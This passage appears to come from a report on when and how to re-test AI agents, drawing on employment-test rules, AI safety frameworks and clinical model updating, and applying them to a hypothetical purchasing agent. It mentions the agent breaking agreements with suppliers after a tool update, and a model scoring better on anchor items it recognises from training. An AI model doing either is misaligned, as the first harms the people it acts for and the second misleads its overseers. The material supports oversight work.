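Practitioners have not agreed on when to retest. Rao and colleagues collected open questions from three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants asked how often to re-evaluate a model, whether time or events should determine the schedule, and even "Does continuous really mean continuous?" One of the reviewed papers raised the questions of what should trigger a re-evaluation and when to stop.

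Other gaps concern the steps before and after an alarm. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and called for thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. One said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear. Another asked how to monitor for drift when people intervene quickly on what the monitor finds, which is the problem of restrictions altering the outcomes.

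The report documents these gaps but doesn't recommend a schedule. Its quotations come from notes on anonymous remarks, so they show what some practitioners struggle with but not how many have the same problems.

### What existing rules ask for

Rules for personnel tests come closest to requiring revalidation. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1978) require US employers to show that a test is valid only if it disproportionately excludes people of one race, sex or ethnic group. Employers can use data showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. They can instead show that the test's content represents the job or that the test measures characteristics the job requires, so the rules don't always require a predictive study.

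The Guidelines set no expiry date for a validity study. They state that there are "no absolutes" and that employers should consider all the circumstances, including the study's method and changes in the job and the labor market. An employer may keep using a test that isn't yet fully supported if it already has substantial evidence of validity and has a study under way to supply the rest within a reasonable time. If that study fails, the employer can't use the permission for interim use as a defense. The professional principles of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, last revised in 2018, also call for periodic review and attention to changes in the work but set no fixed interval.

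The Guidelines are losing their official support for reasons unrelated to how tests age. OPM, the US government's personnel office, has removed references to them from its regulations, citing a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026, which concluded that the Guidelines unlawfully encourage race-conscious decisions. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC, which enforces employment discrimination law, has sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree describes two planned rescissions that are proceeding separately. The Guidelines were still in the Labor Department's regulations in mid-June 2026.

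AI rules mostly create a different duty, to reassess the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, asks developers who sign it to update their safety reports when they have reason to think that the case for a model's safety no longer holds. Its examples include new tools, further training, changed uses and serious incidents. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also submit an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

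It also comes close to requiring developers to revalidate. One of its triggers is a development that undermines the external validity of earlier evaluations, meaning how well they represent behavior outside the test. But it doesn't require a study that compares scores with later outcomes, so a developer could respond with new tests whose predictive validity is just as uncertain.

Early versions of developers' safety frameworks tied retesting to growth in capability, measured partly by effective compute, the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. OpenAI's December 2023 framework called for tests whenever effective compute doubled. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and every three months of further training. Anthropic's October 2024 version required a full reassessment after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated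 improvements. All three developers have since revised their frameworks, so these figures are not current obligations. These triggers also suit tests of dangerous capabilities better than tests of dispositions, because a purchasing agent, for example, can start breaking agreements after a tool update that involves no training.

### How often clinical models need updating

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared schedules for updating a model that used US records to predict which lung-transplant patients would die within a year. They fitted the model to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it at different intervals from 2010 to 2015. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

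The simplest update, *intercept recalibration*, raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk together and estimates only one number. A full refit re-estimates all 15 numbers in the model. The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. The calibration slope should be 1, and a slope near 0 means the predicted differences between patients are almost meaningless.

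| Interval between updates | Number of updates | Brier score, recalibrated | Brier score, refitted | Slope, recalibrated | Slope, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 24 | 0.113 | 0.118 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Two quarters | 12 | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| One year | 6 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Two years | 3 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The Brier score was 0.118 without updates, so refitting every quarter did not improve it. Sixty deaths are too few to estimate 15 parameters, and the refitted model mostly fitted random variation in one quarter's data. Adding the previous seven quarters of data to each refit improved the Brier score to 0.113 and the slope to 0.76. Recalibration did well with little data partly because the main change was simple, a fall in the overall death rate from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2%.

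Schnellinger and colleagues conclude that frequent updates are better whatever the method, but their figures for refitting show the opposite. Even for recalibration, three updates in six years achieved most of the improvement in the Brier score. The study also updates the model for each quarter using the previous quarter's patients, whose one-year outcomes wouldn't be known yet in practice. A real quarterly schedule would always use data that are at least a year old, so frequent updates probably help less than they appear to.

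An alarm can replace the fixed schedule. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, predicted whether hospitalized COVID-19 patients would survive for 28 days. After every 500 patients, they checked the model on the latest 2,000 and updated it if the average gap between predicted and observed survival exceeded three percentage points. Across 25,677 later patients, the average gap was 11.9 points without updates, 2.1 with intercept recalibration and 1.6 when they also adjusted the slope. Fully refitting the model reduced the gap to 1.4 but made it slightly worse at ranking patients by risk.

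Survival had risen by 12 percentage points, from 77% to 89%, and the average error of the model without updates was about the same size. That model still ranked patients nearly as well as before, but the risk attached to each score was now wrong. Correcting those risks takes much less data than correcting a ranking.

Recalibration is not enough if the situation contains something new. Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, note that adjusting the intercept can't add a new predictor or improve the ranking of patients. When they simulated a new treatment and updated the models with only a small set of new data, Bayesian updating ranked patients better than refitting or no update. Bayesian updating starts from the old estimates, treats them as somewhat less certain, and adjusts them using the new data. But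 with real British data on deaths from COVID-19, a rare outcome, no method was best overall.

### Recalibrating the purchasing agent

The company can apply the same method to its test. Write each predicted breach rate p as log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. Recalibration then means estimating a and b in

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Intercept recalibration fixes b at 1. After the tool update, the breach rate for configurations that score about 80% rose from 2% to 8%, which gives a = 1.45. The same shift would raise the breach rate for configurations that score about 60% from 7% to about 24%. If auditors find that these low scorers now break about 24% of their agreements, b is still about 1, and if they find 8%, b is close to zero.

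The clinical advantage of recalibration over refitting applies here only if the company predicts breaches from many scores, such as 20 dispositions. With a single score, estimating a and b is already a full refit. The shift should also apply only to configurations that have the new tool, because recalibrating all agents together would overstate the risk of any agents without it.

### What a smaller test can show

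A cheap test that the company can run after every edit would make change-based prompts more practical. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, studied how well a few results predict the rest. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the possible combinations filled in, and found that two numbers per model and two per benchmark explain most of the pattern:

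transformed score ≈ (model's first number × benchmark's first number) + (model's second × benchmark's second)

The transformation is again the log-odds. Their method estimates these numbers from the known scores and uses them to fill in the missing ones. With five well-chosen benchmarks as input, the median error for a model's other scores was 3.9 percentage points, and with five cheaper ones it was 4.6. The researchers chose both sets using the same collection of scores, which probably makes the errors look smaller than they would be for new models. In a stricter test on 27 models, they used only scores from before each model's release plus five of the model's own, and the median error was 4.8 points.

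That median error is about as large as the five-point change in cooperation that the purchasing company will tolerate, and half of the errors are larger. The benchmarks also mostly measure capabilities such as mathematics and coding, which tend to rise together. Nobody has shown that cooperation follows the same pattern, and the centipede game suggests that it may not. GPT-5.4 stopped passing where GPT-5.1 had always passed, even though newer models usually score higher on capability tests.

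A more basic problem is that the method predicts a missing score from patterns in other models. If an update makes the purchasing agent depart from those patterns, the prediction will be wrong when the company needs it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos stress that a predictable benchmark is still worth running because it can reveal where a model fails. The company could use predicted scores to decide which test to run first, but it shouldn't record them as re-measurements.

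Selecting items within one test is closer to what the company needs. The paper cites MetaBench, which kept 3% of the items in six benchmarks while preserving their overall conclusions. Most such methods need item-by-item results from many models, which a company with only a few configurations doesn't have. The company would do better to choose a few hundred matches that cover every type of opponent and payoff, and keep them fixed.

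### Linking old and new versions of a test

A fixed test set has to be revised eventually, because opponents go out of date and scenarios leak into training data. If the company still has the old configuration, it can run that configuration on both versions of the test and compare the scores. This is easier with an agent than with people, because clearing the agent's memory prevents practice on one version from affecting the other. If the old configuration is no longer available, the company needs *anchor items*, which are scenarios that appear in both versions. The agent plays these afresh each time, unlike the human-graded anchor cases described earlier, which are finished transcripts for checking a grader.

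Suppose the March configuration scored 80% on the old test and 82% on the anchor items. In September, a new configuration scores 70% on the new test and 77% on the same anchors.

1. The anchor score fell by five points, and the anchors didn't change, so the agents differ by about five points.
2. The September agent would therefore have scored about 75% on the old test.
3. It scored 70% on the new test, so the new test is about five points harder.
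4. The old passing score of 70% corresponds to about 65% on the new test.

Without the anchors, the company might have concluded that cooperation had fallen by ten points. But the adjustment needs a lot of data. With 100 anchor matches in each round, the five-point fall has a standard error of 5.7 points. Playing each of the 100 scenarios eight times reduces the standard error to about two points and costs around $1,500 per round.

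The method assumes that the agents differ by as much on the anchors as on the rest of the test. If the September agent recognizes the anchors from its training and cooperates more because of that, the company will think the new test is harder than it is and set the passing score too low. The company should keep the anchors private, make them as varied as the whole test, and investigate any anchor whose result changes very differently from the others. Even a perfect link only puts the two sets of scores on one scale, and doesn't show that the new test predicts broken agreements.

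### A staged response

The company can combine these methods into the sequence below, which starts with the cheapest check. Earlier sections gave evidence for many of its parts, but nobody has tested the whole sequence on an AI agent. The company would also have to adapt the numbers to its own costs.

The known change here is the tool update that lets the agent cancel an order with a single command. Ideally, the company would start retesting before it releases the tool widely. In the table, we assume that a limited number of orders go through the new version.

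| Stage | New evidence and approximate cost | Result in the example | Use allowed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Logs and grader | configuration records, order logs and regraded anchor cases; a few hours of work | the command is new, and the grader hasn't changed | a person approves every cancellation |
| 2. Small fixed set | 290 matches; $530 | the agent still cooperates in 80% of matches | the same |
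| 3. Audit sample | 200 random agreements; $40,000 | 16 breaches, where the old rate predicts four | the same, with no expansion to other departments |
| 4. Validation study | 80 more agreements, from configurations scoring near 60%; $16,000 | about 24% or about 8% broken | small, supervised orders for the low scorers |

**Stage 1** can end the investigation early. If the anchor cases show that the grader has become stricter, the company should repair the test and not change the agent. If only the mix of tasks has changed, it can reweight old results. Here the logs show a new way to break an agreement, so the company restricts that command and continues the investigation.

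**Stage 2** can justify adding a restriction but not lifting one. If the score had fallen below 70%, the approval would lapse immediately. A score of 80% doesn't justify removing the approval step, because the matches don't involve the new command. If the company ran the audits only after a bad score, it would miss the tool update every time. Audits should therefore follow any change that the matches don't cover, whatever the score.

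**Stage 3** needs a decision rule that the company writes down before it sees the results. For example, it could continue to stage 4 if it finds eight or more breaches in 200 agreements. It would then continue about 5% of the time if the true breach rate were still 2%, and about 99% of the time if the rate had risen to 8%. The rule does better than the earlier comparison of two samples because it treats the old 2% as known. It is much less reliable for a smaller rise. If the rate had doubled to 4%, the company would continue only about 55% of the time.

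Because a person now approves cancellations, the auditors should count blocked breaches as well as completed ones. That reviewer can identify many blocked breaches the same day, but other kinds of breach still need the full four months of follow-up.

**Stage 4** tests whether the score still separates riskier configurations from safer ones. About 80 agreements from each group are enough to distinguish a breach rate of 24% from one of 8%, and the company has already audited the approved group. The low-scoring group should include several configurations, since 80 agreements from only one would provide little evidence about the test. The full study of 276 configurations makes sense only for a developer or an industry group whose test many companies use to make decisions.

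If the low scorers break about 24% of their agreements, the company can keep the test and recalibrate it, but raising the passing score won't restore the old level of safety. If each additional point keeps lowering the log-odds of a breach by the same amount, even a configuration that cooperates in every match would break about 2.3% of its agreements. The company would have to keep the approval step or remove the command. If the low scorers break only about 8%, the company should stop using the score for approvals and build a test in which the agent can cancel an agreement with a single command. Until that test has its own outcome data, the company can let the agent handle orders with the old tools, provided that audits confirm the breach rate with those tools is still about 2%.
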